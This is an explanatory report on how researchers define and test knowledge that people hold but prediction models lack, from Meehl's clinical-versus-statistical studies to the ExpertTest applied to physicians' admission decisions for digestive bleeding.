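# What people know that AI models do not: defining and measuring unique human knowledge

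## How people and models come to judge the same case

In the research literature, unique human knowledge means information that a person has about a case, that bears on its outcome, and that an AI model working on the same case can neither observe nor reliably infer. Whether people have such knowledge matters wherever a professional makes decisions with a model's prediction at hand, such as a physician choosing whom to admit to hospital, a parole board, or a manager reviewing job applications. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) points out that a physician can examine the patient, while a risk score typically has only the structured data in the health record. The physician has grounds to depart from the score sometimes if the examination reveals something informative, but otherwise departures from a good score will mostly add mistakes.

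### The setting and its terms

A manager is hiring a salesperson. The *outcome*, Y, is what she would like to know in advance, say the applicant's performance score after a year, out of 100. Her firm has a model that predicts Y from the *model inputs*, X: the CV, a test result and the years of experience. The manager has read the CV too, and researchers call the information she shares with the model the *overlap*. She has also telephoned a former employer, who told her that nearly all of the applicant's record sales came from one client, inherited from a colleague. This is *private information*, U, which means information a person has about a case that the model's inputs do not contain. The letters come from *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group of computer scientists and physicians.

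Not everything in U amounts to unique human knowledge. Suppose the manager also noticed a firm handshake. The model has no record of the handshake, but if handshakes have nothing to do with sales, it is of no use to her. Suppose she learned that the applicant lives an hour away. That might bear on performance, but a model could work it out from the address on the CV. The inherited client is a better candidate, because it probably does bear on next year's sales and the model has no way to reconstruct it. (Researchers do not all draw these lines in the same place.)

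Before she sees any advice, the manager makes an *initial judgement* of 50. The model's advice is 70, and she settles on a *final judgement* of 58. She has moved eight of the twenty points towards the advice, so her *weight on advice* is 0.4. *Deference* is the general word for how closely final judgements follow the model. An *override* is a final judgement that departs from the advice. The term fits best when the choice is yes or no, as when the model recommends hiring an applicant and the manager turns the applicant down. For such choices one can also measure the *agreement rate*, the share of cases in which her final judgement matches the model's advice. If she sees the advice from the start, there is no record of her initial judgement, and it is much harder to tell how the advice affected her thinking.

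This report uses two measures of how good a judgement was. Squared error is the square of the gap between a forecast and the outcome, usually averaged over many cases, so one big miss counts for more than several small ones. Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no judgements that turn out right. If the applicant goes on to score 55, the manager's first guess has a squared error of 25, the model's advice 225 and her final judgement 9. In this case, she and the model did better together than either did alone. When that holds on average over many cases, researchers call it *complementarity*.

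### Less accurate, yet better informed

It is tempting to find out whether the manager knows anything special by comparing her errors with the model's. Alur and colleagues give a small example that shows why this fails. Let the outcome be the sum of what the model can use, what only the expert can use, and some noise:

Y = X + U + ε₁

A model that minimises squared error will simply predict X. The expert has both X and U but works crudely. She registers only whether each is good or bad news, counting +1 or −1, with some noise of her own:

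Ŷ = sign(X) + sign(U) + ε₂

Here Ŷ is her forecast. This example leaves out the noise and measures performance as points above or below average. X is +6 or −6 and U is +1 or −1, with all combinations equally likely. The model is always off by one point, a squared error of 1. The expert is always off by five, a squared error of 25, because she treats a six-point difference in the file as if it were worth one. Multiplying all her forecasts by the best single factor still leaves an average squared error of 12.5, so she would rank far below the model on accuracy.

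Yet anyone who has both X and her forecast can work out U exactly. If X is +6 and she says 0 instead of 2, then U must be −1, and the right forecast is 5. Combining her forecast with X therefore removes the model's error completely, even though her forecast is poor on its own. An expert who uses only the file, so that Ŷ is just sign(X), has nothing to add to the model, but has a squared error of 26, hardly different from her 25.

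So there are two questions, who predicts better and who knows something extra, and the older literature mostly answered the first.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparison back to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees from Illinois prisons. Burgess took 21 facts about each parolee, such as the crime, the sentence and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists made their own predictions and, unlike the count, could call a case doubtful. When two of the psychiatrists predicted success, they were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right 30 and 51 per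 cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the count.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered studies of this kind in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl used "clinical prediction" to mean that a person weighs the evidence in their head, perhaps after discussing it with colleagues. In statistical (or actuarial, or mechanical) prediction, an equation, a table or a simple count combines the evidence and always gives the same answer for the same facts. The two methods differ in how they combine evidence, not in the kind of evidence they can use. For example, an equation can include an interviewer's impression, and a psychologist can interpret test scores without a formula.

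In several of the studies, the people had far more information than the formula used. Theodore Sarbin compared five counsellors at Minnesota with a two-variable equation in predicting the grades of 162 new students. A clerk put each student's high-school rank and aptitude score into the equation. The counsellors had those two numbers and also an interviewer's notes, a vocational interest test, a personality inventory, further aptitude tests, an eight-page form the student had filled in, and an interview of their own. The additional material gave them no visible advantage. Their forecasts correlated with women's grades at .69, compared with .70 for the equation (1 would be a perfect linear match), and with men's grades at .35, compared with .45. Meehl treated the gap as statistically insignificant in 1954, but Grove and Meehl later called the men's difference significant.

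In another study in the book, some counsellors saw an equation's prediction before giving their own, which is closer to how people now work with AI models. Melton had fourteen counsellors interview 543 freshmen for 45 minutes to an hour each and forecast their first-year grades. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the other three were more accurate, but not significantly. According to the passage excerpted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, counsellors who knew the equation's answer tended to be less accurate than the equation, though the result was only borderline significant. Poor predictors who could consult the equation's predictions rose to the level of the good ones, but most of them would have been more accurate still if they had simply given the equation's answer.

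In his 1954 book, Meehl counted between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict one was, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. He noted that nearly all the studies predicted success in training, return to crime, or recovery from psychosis, and that there was little information about how skilled the clinicians were. Grove and Meehl summarise a later meta-analysis that supported his result, covering 136 studies on subjects from medical diagnosis to the bankruptcy of firms. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the remaining 64. Neither the clinicians' experience nor their years of training made much difference. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a retrospective on Meehl's work, found that his 1954 conclusion had stood up extremely well.

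In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula had, plus some it lacked. The formula never had more information than the clinicians. Like the manager, most of the clinicians had X plus the private information U, while the formula had only X, yet they were usually no more accurate than the formula.

The extra facts may have been worthless, or they may have been useful but lost when people made their forecasts, as in the example with the six-point file. Meehl describes a case that suggests the second. Skilled readers of social-work interviews rated several fairly complex factors in each client's situation, and a crude index built from those ratings correlated at .52 with the client's later progress in a fresh sample of 47. When the same readers predicted progress directly from the same interviews, they did no better than chance and did not agree with one another.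 They could evidently perceive something that mattered but could not combine their observations into an accurate prediction. Grove and Meehl therefore see no objection to feeding a clinician's rating or a nurse's chart note into an equation, which in the notation used here moves it from U to X.

### The broken leg

Meehl also supplied the best-known argument for the other side. A sociologist has an equation that predicts who will go to the cinema, and it gives Professor X a high probability of going tonight (.90 in the 1954 book, .84 in Grove and Meehl's retelling). The sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken a leg and, in the retelling, is immobilised in a hip cast. The sociologist should obviously abandon the equation's prediction, because a broken leg outweighs all the other facts together but is too rare for whoever built the equation to have included it.

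Each kind of such fact is rare, but there may be a great many kinds, and together they could cover a sizeable share of cases, so their rarity is not a reason to ignore them. This is the most serious reason for keeping a person in charge of a formula. The manager could appeal to it, since her knowledge of the inherited client is like knowledge of the broken leg.

Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl answered in a 1989 review in *Science* that people, left to themselves, find too many broken legs, so their overrides spoil more correct predictions than they rescue wrong ones. Grove and Meehl reach much the same conclusion by arithmetic. Suppose a clinician and a formula agree on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. They are equally accurate on those 80, and exactly one of them is right on each of the other 20. If the clinician were right on more than ten of the 20, he or she would be more accurate overall.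 Studies show that clinicians are not more accurate overall, so their departures from the formula must tend to be wrong. Grove and Meehl think people miss this because they remember the cases they saved, or could have saved, and forget the ones they spoiled.

The arithmetic is sound, but it supports a slightly weaker conclusion than the one they draw. Where the formula was clearly ahead, clinicians must have been wrong in most disagreements. But half of the studies were ties, which the meta-analysis defined as a difference smaller than roughly ten percentage points. If the clinician and the formula disagree in 20 of 100 cases, a tie of that width is compatible with the clinician having been right in anywhere from a quarter to three quarters of the disagreements, so these studies provide little evidence about how good the clinicians' departures from the formula were.

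Grove and Meehl themselves point out that many disagreements have nothing to do with special facts. The clinician has given the ordinary facts the wrong weights, or weighed them differently from one day to the next. Suppose that four of the 20 disagreements are real broken-leg cases, on which the clinician is right every time, and the other sixteen are slips of this sort, on which the clinician is right five times. The clinician then gets 69 of the 100 cases right and the formula 71. If the clinician gave up only the four good overrides, the clinician's score would drop to 65. If the clinician kept those four and followed the formula everywhere else, it would rise to 75. The numbers are invented, but they show how a poor record of overriding can conceal overrides worth having. Grove and Meehl advised that, if research bore this out, clinicians should learn to override only when the case is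 clear-cut. In 1996 they knew of no study that had looked into it.

The original broken-leg case is clear-cut because two things are nearly certain. Anyone can check that the leg is in a cast, and everyone knows how a cast affects a person's evening. Most of what a parole board or a dean learns about someone is neither as easy to check nor as clear in its effect, and the same is largely true of the manager's discovery. The former employer may have been mistaken or resentful, and a salesperson who inherited one large client may still be good at finding others. The manager may be right to mark the applicant down, but her confidence doesn't show whether she has found a real broken leg or imagined one, since a manager who dislikes an applicant's handshake can feel just as sure. Her overall accuracy doesn't show this either, because it combines her good overrides with her mistaken ones.

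## What counts as knowledge that only the human has

A researcher has to decide what counts as a real broken leg before checking whether the manager has found one. Several existing definitions agree on easy cases like the inherited client but disagree on others. The choice of definition can determine whether the right response is to listen to the manager or to fix the model.

### Cannot see, or does not use

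Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, define unique human knowledge as private, tacit or context-specific information that an AI system can neither observe directly nor reliably infer. In their hiring experiment, it is a rating of each candidate's personality fit, which the AI never receives. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, use the broader term "private information" for any predictive information that the algorithm does not take into account, although they also describe it more narrowly as information the algorithm has no access to. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how far to adjust a model's forecast instead of asking for their own forecast. The adjustment is meant to cover whatever the person knows that is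 "unused by the algorithm".

Other researchers use different names for much the same thing. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) discusses contextual information, which people may have and a model may lack because, for technical or economic reasons, nobody has digitised it. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) mentions the term "unobservables" for things like a patient's physical appearance or what a judge learns from dealing with a defendant in person.

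"Cannot observe" and "does not take into account" differ when a model has a fact but does not use it. Suppose the firm's model receives the dates of the applicant's previous jobs but gives them no weight, and the manager notices a two-year gap. If the gap predicts performance, she has private information in the broad sense of Balakrishnan and colleagues, but not unique knowledge in the sense of Chen and colleagues, because the model can observe the dates too.

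The definitions also differ on whether the information must be relevant. Balakrishnan and colleagues require it to be predictive. Chen and colleagues' definition doesn't mention the outcome, so read literally it would cover the firm handshake, but they clearly mean useful information, since they call it crucial for deciding whether to override the AI. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) are stricter in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, where they treat information as valuable only to the extent that it could, in theory, improve someone's decisions. By that standard, news that raises the chance of rain from 80 to 90 per cent has no value to a person who would take an umbrella either way.

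### Local knowledge and tacit knowledge

The words "context-specific" and "tacit" come from different lines of thought, and it helps to keep them apart.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that a central planner could not run an economy well because the necessary knowledge is scattered among many people and never comes together in one mind. He meant knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", rather than scientific knowledge, which a panel of experts might assemble. Examples include knowing that a machine stands partly idle, or that a firm has surplus stock it could use when supplies are interrupted. A shipper may earn a living by knowing which tramp steamers would otherwise sail half empty. Hayek wrote that practically everyone has some "unique information" of this kind, and that others can benefit from it only if they leave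 the decision to that person or make it with their active cooperation.

Hayek argues that a planner can't simply collect this knowledge, partly because circumstances keep changing and someone has to act on it promptly. He adds that it would reach the planner as statistics, which lump together items that differ in location or quality, even though those differences may matter for the decision. This lumping is less of a problem for a modern AI model, which can make a separate prediction for each case and may be able to read free text, so nobody has to average the details away first. Timing is still much the same problem, because the model can't use a fact about this morning's supplies until a person or a sensor has passed it on.

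Most of Hayek's examples are easy to put into words. The shipper could name the half-empty ship in one sentence. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, was interested in knowledge that people have but cannot put into words. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins its argument with the claim that "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist may not know how she keeps her balance, or may be wrong about it. People recognise a familiar face at a glance, but any description they could give would fit millions of others. Polanyi recalls that Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over pictures of a suspected accomplice called Gold and recognised Gold only after seeing a film of him walking. Conversely, medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but this is of no use until they have learnt to recognise them in patients.

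Polanyi explains this by distinguishing between attending to a thing and relying on it. A physician attends to an illness by relying on many small signs, such as skin colour or breathing. She is aware of the signs through the illness they indicate, so she cannot list them, and if she focused on one, it would stop working as a sign. She may still be conscious of them, just as a skier is intensely aware of every part of his body but cannot state the principles by which he stays upright.

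Tacit knowledge can become explicit. In one experiment that Polanyi describes, psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain syllables. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked which ones they were. Once somebody had identified the syllables, they were easy to notice.

Tacit knowledge is unique to a person only if the scene it came from is missing from the model's inputs. A radiologist may be unable to say how she recognises a tumour, but a model can still learn to recognise one from thousands of labelled scans, because nobody has to tell it which features to look for. However, a scan does not show how the patient looked on walking into the room. Tacit knowledge of this kind is especially hard to replace, because the person who was there cannot describe what the model is missing.

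### Skill, preference, noise and false belief

When the manager overrides the model and turns out to be right, she may have had private information, or she may just have read the CV better. Hemmer and colleagues separate these possibilities by describing how a person or a model takes in information, processes it and produces a decision. They call a difference in the information taken in an *information asymmetry*, and a difference in what the two can do with the same information a *capability asymmetry*. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient has information that a model given only the scan does not. Someone who can learn a task from a few examples, where a model would need a vast number, has a capability that the model lacks. Both asymmetries can also favour the machine, as when a driver-assistance system uses laser measurements that no driver can perceive, or a model detects differences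 too small for a person to see.

The distinction matters because a better model can close a capability gap with the inputs it already has. If the manager notices that two jobs on the CV overlap in time, a model could learn to notice that too. If a person uses only the model's inputs, X, her judgement is some function of X. With enough past cases, a good enough model could learn the best possible function of X, and her judgement would then add nothing. But a model could not learn about the inherited client from CVs, however many it was trained on.

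Experience is hard to place in this scheme. A manager who has watched a dozen inherited clients leave within a year knows a pattern that the model may not have the data to learn. Rastogi and colleagues class past experience as an input, alongside information about the case at hand. But the pattern is not a fact about that case, and a model with more records could learn it, so for the purposes of U it is more like skill. Skill and information can also be hard to separate in practice. For example, only people at the bedside can see how a patient breathes, and some of them lack the skill to interpret it.

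In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) object that the whole scheme is too general because it does not describe how a person and a model compare what they have and combine it into a joint decision. This is a fair criticism of the scheme as a theory of teamwork, but it is still useful for sorting possible advantages.

Preferences can also look like knowledge. In an example from Rastogi and colleagues, a banker may care about keeping up a relationship with a client as well as about the risk of default. If she approves a loan that the model would refuse, she may estimate the same risk as the model but also want to keep the client. The model may also be predicting the wrong thing. Rastogi and colleagues describe a hospital tool that used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for the patient's need for care, which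 contributed to worse decisions about Black patients than about white ones. A doctor who overrode such a tool for a very sick patient who had received little treatment might greatly improve a forecast of need without improving a forecast of costs. Researchers therefore have to specify the outcome before asking whether anybody knows something extra about it. For some outcomes, a preference is itself information. If Y is whether an applicant will accept a job in another city, knowing the applicant's own wishes would help the model predict it.

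The manager's ratings also contain noise. She might rate the same applicant, on the same facts, at 50 on Monday and 56 on Friday. The model cannot see or infer this variation, so it is private in a trivial sense, but it is unrelated to next year's sales. Noise can also obscure real information. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proves, for simplified models of forecasting, that people's random error makes it better to ask them for the adjustment than for a complete forecast. This is presumably because a complete forecast requires the manager to weigh the shared facts again, and her errors in doing so get mixed up with what she knows about the client.

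A false belief isn't knowledge, but a false report can still meet the definitions above. They are stated in terms of information, so they require a signal to help predict the outcome, whether or not its content is true. If the former employer was wrong about the client, the manager believes something that is not in the model's inputs, but her belief isn't knowledge. Suppose, though, that former employers tend to run down people they hope to win back. A bad reference would then be false but also a good sign about the applicant, and someone who understood the habit could predict better with the reference than without it. The reference would be information in the statistical sense, though nobody would ordinarily call its content knowledge.

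### Whether a theory can be private information

Felin and Holweg (2024) make a stronger claim for people in *Theory Is All You Need*. They argue that the human advantage lies mainly in causal theories, which let people go beyond existing data altogether, and that AI therefore should not replace human decision-makers under uncertainty.

They start from the premise that AI learns from records of the past. A large language model is trained on trillions of words to predict which word is likely to come next, and its answers reflect what people have written most often. They imagine such a model in 1633, trained on everything published up to then. Its answer to a question about Galileo's view that the Earth moves round the Sun would be that the view is delusional, because the vast majority of those texts put the Earth at the centre. Its answers would be more likely to support the astrology of the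 eminent astronomer Tycho Brahe.

The comparison is a little unfair to the model, since most scholars in 1633 would have given the same answers, and Galileo was not a typical human. Modern models are also shaped by more than the frequency of a claim. Chen and colleagues point out that recent reasoning models explore several lines of argument and learn from rewards for their answers (reinforcement learning) as well as from existing text. The best models now solve problems that nobody had solved before, so Felin and Holweg's further claim that language models do not reason and cannot generate new knowledge is out of date. They did say in a footnote that they were describing past and current AI, and that future systems might replicate the abilities they regard as human.

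Their next premise is that a data-driven system's beliefs are proportional to the evidence, whereas new knowledge often begins with a belief that the evidence does not yet support or even contradicts. They call this a "data-belief asymmetry", and their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that a flying machine was impossible because no bird weighing more than 50 pounds can fly. Lord Kelvin, the leading physicist, declared that he had not "the slightest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died attempting to fly in 1896. In 1903, the year the Wright brothers succeeded, the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one million to ten million years. Yet Wilbur Wright had written in 1900 that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible".

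The Wrights may not have believed more than the evidence allowed. The weight of birds is weak evidence about machines with engines, so a careful reasoner could have given flight a reasonable chance without contradicting any data. Besides, a project with one chance in twenty of success can be worth attempting if the prize is large. Felin and Holweg measure the strength of a belief by a person's readiness to act on it, but that readiness also depends on what there is to gain. They admit that they picked the example with hindsight, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is deluded or merely early. The manager who feels sure about her applicant faces the same difficulty.

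The last step of the argument is that people turn such beliefs into knowledge by working out causes and running experiments. The Wrights divided flight into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering. While LeConte had looked at how much birds weigh, the brothers looked at how birds hold their wings when they turn. They built a wind tunnel, tested different wings, and found that some of Lilienthal's figures overstated the lift.

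This is the most persuasive part of the case, and it shows how a theory is related to private information. The Wright brothers started with records of earlier attempts that others could also consult, but they had a better idea of what to look for in them, which is a capability. Once they had measured lift themselves, they also had data that Kelvin lacked, which is ordinary private information. Similarly, a manager who suspects that record sales often depend on a single client has a theory, and she gains private information only when she acts on it by calling the former employer to ask.

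*Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, ranks the tasks of business strategy by the causal reasoning they require. The easiest is forecasting what will happen if a trend continues. Estimating the effect of a familiar action and imagining the effect of an untried one are harder, and the hardest is devising a new causal model that would make some goal attainable. The essay assigns the framing of the problem to people at every level, at least for now. It leaves open the empirical question of whether AI will need to reason causally to take on more of this work or will manage it by other means.

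### Hidden from whom

So far, "hidden" has meant hidden from the model, but the researcher who later studies the decisions may see different information about the case. Suppose a hospital's model reads the nurses' notes, while the researcher, for privacy reasons, receives only the coded fields. If the doctors' judgements predict outcomes better than the coded fields do, the researcher may conclude that the doctors know something the model doesn't, even though their advantage comes from notes the model also read. A researcher can also see more than the model, as in an experiment that deliberately withholds a fact from it. The word "unobservables" can cause this confusion, because it can refer to what the researcher cannot observe or to what the model cannot.

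People may even be unaware that they have private information. The physician may rely on a patient's breathing without noticing that she does. The manager may remember the telephone call but assume that somebody entered it in the file. She then does not know that her knowledge is private, and may see no reason to depart from the model's advice. Chen and colleagues observe that a system that asked users for their knowledge might depend on whether they are aware of having it, recognise that the AI lacks it and can put it into words. The manager fails only to recognise that the AI does not know about the call. The physician may know that the model never saw the patient and still be unable to say what she noticed.

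### Hard cases

The table applies the two main definitions, read literally, to cases on which they give different or uncertain answers.

| What the person has | Unique human knowledge (Chen and colleagues) | Private information, broad sense (Balakrishnan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| A predictive fact in the inputs that the model ignores | No | Yes |
| A fact that the model infers from a proxy | Not if the inference is reliable | Only what the proxy misses |
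| A useful fact that the person could type into a prompt | Until she types it | Until the model uses it |
| A hunch that she cannot put into words | If it rests on something outside the inputs | If it predicts the outcome and the model has not allowed for it |
| A true but irrelevant fact outside the inputs | Yes | No |

A fact in the patient's record may not be in the model's inputs. If a model receives only coded fields, a doctor's note is as unavailable to it as a telephone call, though the note would be much easier to provide. If the model receives the note but its output does not change, the note may be unimportant, or the model may be missing a relevant pattern, perhaps because its training data contained too few similar notes. The doctor cannot tell which from the patient's file. Retraining could help the model use a relevant note, unless no model of that type could express the pattern.

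Uniqueness is a matter of degree because a model can use proxies to guess facts missing from its inputs. For example, a nurse may know that a patient smokes, while the model's inputs omit smoking but include prescriptions for nicotine patches. If half of all smokers have such a prescription, the model can make a good guess about them, so the nurse adds little for those patients but may add a lot for the rest. The same kind of fact can therefore be unique for some patients but not others, and the phrase "reliably infer" does not specify how good the guess has to be.

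Chatbots raise a difficulty that older risk scores did not. A score with ten fixed fields has no place for the inherited client, but the manager could describe the client to a chatbot in one sentence. The chatbot cannot discover this fact, but it can use it once she supplies it. She may therefore be needed to supply the fact but not to make the decision, which is close to Hayek's alternative of deciding with a person's active cooperation. She still has to think of mentioning the client, and the chatbot still has to give the fact a sensible weight. Chen and colleagues suggest studying systems in which users can ask whether the AI has considered something they know, or in which the AI asks users for their insights before it makes a recommendation.

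A hunch is harder to pass on than a fact because the manager can't type her reasons. She can still type a rating from 1 to 5, much as the readers in Meehl's social-work study rated what they perceived in the interviews. Hayek's account of prices suggests why a number might be enough. When tin becomes scarce, its users learn from the higher price that they should use less, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or a new use has appeared. A rating can likewise convey what someone concluded without the details they noticed. But unlike a fact, a rating gives the model no way to check whether the manager's unease comes from the CV, which the model already has. Only a record of many hunches and their outcomes can show whether they contain any information.

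Nobody can tell whether a fact is irrelevant by examining it alone. Guo and colleagues give the example of two signals that are each as random as a coin toss, where the outcome depends on whether they match. Neither signal predicts the outcome alone, but together they determine it. Something similar could happen in hiring. Suppose that half of a firm's sales vacancies are in a French-speaking region and half in a German-speaking one, and that half of the applicants speak only French and half only German. If the CV gives the language and only the manager knows where the vacancy is, her knowledge doesn't help predict who will sell well by itself, but it helps a great deal when combined with the CV. A fact's relevance therefore depends on whether it improves the prediction for someone who already has the model's inputs.

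In most of these cases, whether knowledge is unique depends at least as much on the model as on the fact. Knowledge is unique relative to a particular model, with particular inputs, on a particular date. Knowledge about the inherited client is unique relative to the firm's model, but not relative to a chatbot that the manager told this morning. If the firm starts to transcribe its reference calls, next year's model may have such clients among its inputs, even though managers will know exactly what they knew before. The passage of time can also add unique knowledge, because a model whose inputs stop at last month lacks whatever has happened since. Evidence that physicians know something that a ten-item risk score leaves out therefore does not show whether they know anything that a model with access to their notes leaves out.

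## Testing whether people know something the model's inputs leave out

Anyone who had X and the crude expert's forecast could work out U exactly, but only because the example left out noise. Real judgements vary from day to day and real outcomes depend partly on luck, so researchers can detect private information only as a pattern over many cases. Adding noise to the example shows how much of the expert's knowledge they can still recover from her forecasts.

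### A worse forecast that improves a better one

Let the outcome again be Y = X + U + ε₁ and the expert's forecast Ŷ = sign(X) + sign(U) + ε₂. This time X, U and the two noise terms are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The model's prediction is X, so its error is U + ε₁ and its mean squared error is 1 + 1 = 2.00. The expert's mean squared error is 2.81, with 1.00 from ε₁, 1.00 from her own noise ε₂, and 0.81 from reducing X and U to plus or minus one. Multiplying her forecasts by the best constant factor lowers her error to 2.15, still higher than the model's.

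But her forecast can correct the model. If she had used only the file, she would have said sign(X), give or take some noise. The gap between her forecast and sign(X) is therefore a mixture of sign(U) and noise, and the best linear correction adds two fifths of that gap to the model's prediction:

corrected forecast = X + 0.4 × (Ŷ − sign(X))

Suppose X is 1.5 and she says 2.3. The file accounts for 1 of her 2.3, which leaves 1.3, so the corrected forecast is 1.5 + 0.52 = 2.02. Over many cases, the correction lowers the mean squared error from 2.00 to 1.68. Exact knowledge of U would lower it to 1.00, so the correction achieves about a third of the possible gain, and her rounding and noise prevent the rest.

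A second forecaster uses only the file and forecasts sign(X) plus noise, with a mean squared error of 3.40. The gap between his forecast and sign(X) is just noise, so the best weight to give it is zero and the error stays at 2.00. As before, you can't tell from the two forecasters' errors, 2.81 and 3.40, which one is worth consulting. Alur and colleagues simulated a version with evenly spread values of X and U and found the same order of errors: 1.33 for the model, 2.67 for the expert, and 1.92 for the expert after the best rescaling.

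The correction above relies on knowing that the file-only part of the forecast is sign(X), which no real analyst would know. An analyst could instead fit a linear regression of the outcome on X and Ŷ, which in this example gives an error of 1.73, nearly as low as the correction's.

In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990), the marketing researchers Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch took managers' forecasts of quantities such as catalogue sales, removed the part that a statistical model could account for, and tested whether the remainder helped predict the actual outcomes. They treated this remainder as the manager's intuition. They also found that simple averages of the manager's and the model's forecasts were more accurate than either alone.

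A residual of this kind can contain skill as well as information. Suppose sales jump once a product's advertising budget passes some threshold, but the firm's model fits a straight line between budget and sales. A manager who knows about the threshold will have a residual that predicts sales, even if she has seen only the file. To separate skill from information, researchers need cases where no one could improve on the model by interpreting the file differently.

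### Swapping judgements between identical cases

The 2023 paper by Alur and colleagues turns this idea into a statistical test called ExpertTest. Its null hypothesis, the claim that the data may lead a researcher to reject, is

H₀: Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Conditional independence here means that the person's judgement adds no information about the outcome once the model inputs are known. This holds if she has no private information, or if what she has, such as noticing a firm handshake, doesn't help predict the outcome. It also holds if she knows something useful but her judgement does not reflect it, so the test can detect only the information that people use, which may be less than they have.

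Imagine two patients with identical inputs. One went on to bleed badly and the other did not, and the physician admitted one and sent the other home. If the physician knew nothing beyond the inputs, the admission was equally likely to go to either patient. A single lucky choice means little, but a long run of them would be hard to explain. ExpertTest works as follows:

1. Pair up the cases, starting with the two whose inputs are closest, until there are L pairs.
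2. Compute the person's loss over these cases, which can be the number of wrong decisions or the squared error.
3. Toss a coin for each pair and, on heads, swap the two judgements while leaving the inputs and outcomes in place. Compute the loss again. Do this K times, say 1,000, always starting from the original data.
4. Count the shuffled sets that have a lower loss than the original, settling ties by a coin toss. Add one and divide by K + 1. The result is the p-value.

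If the judgements contain no information beyond X, the original data set is equivalent to another shuffle, so it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The p-value is the probability of getting a rank at least as good as the person's by luck alone. The test doesn't require a theory of how the person thinks or a particular model to compare her with. Because it holds the inputs fixed, a rejection is evidence that her judgements contain information no algorithm could get from those inputs alone.

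In the simulated example, with 1,000 cases and 100 pairs, the test detected the crude expert's private information in 94 per cent of trials at the usual 5 per cent threshold. When the researchers also matched the cases on U, which left her with no private information, the test gave a false positive in 3 per cent of trials.

Most data sets do not contain enough identical pairs, so the test has to use similar ones, which can make it detect private information that isn't there. Suppose one patient in a pair has slightly worse blood pressure than the other. That patient is a little more likely to have a bad outcome and also a little more likely to be admitted by a physician who looks only at the chart. Swapping the decisions will then tend to raise the loss even though the physician has no private information. Alur and colleagues prove a limit on these false alarms that grows with the number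 of pairs and with the mismatch in the worst-matched pair. They also simulated 500 cases with three inputs and a forecaster who knew only those inputs. When they forced all 500 into pairs, the test wrongly reported private information every time.

Using fewer pairs avoids bad matches but makes real knowledge harder to detect. In another simulation, every pair had identical inputs and opposite outcomes. With 150 pairs, the test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an expert who ordered about 60 per cent of them correctly. With 25 pairs, the expert had to order about 75 per cent correctly for the same chance of detection.

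### Physicians and bleeding patients

The same paper applies the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. A physician had to decide whether to admit each patient. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score, is meant to help with this decision. It runs from 0 to 23 and is based on blood pressure, pulse, two blood tests, fainting, black stools, heart failure, liver disease and the patient's sex. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

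The model inputs, X, are the nine items in the score. The researchers treat the decision to admit a patient as the physician's prediction, Ŷ, of an adverse outcome. The outcome, Y, is adverse if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and came back with bleeding within 30 days.

| Who is admitted | Share of patients admitted | Accuracy | Adverse outcomes correctly admitted | Other patients correctly sent home |
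|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the physicians chose | 86% | 0.55 | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 0.60 | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 0.66 | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 0.79 | 73% | 84% |

The most accurate threshold has an accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.55 for the physicians, but nobody would want to use it because it sends home more than a quarter of the patients who have an adverse outcome. The physicians sent home about one in a hundred of those patients. They admitted 86 per cent of all patients, although only about 42 per cent needed it, presumably because they consider a missed bleed far worse than an unnecessary night in hospital. A fairer comparison is with the rule of admitting everyone who scores above 1. This rule catches nearly as many adverse outcomes as the physicians did and admits fewer people, so the score is at least competitive with them.

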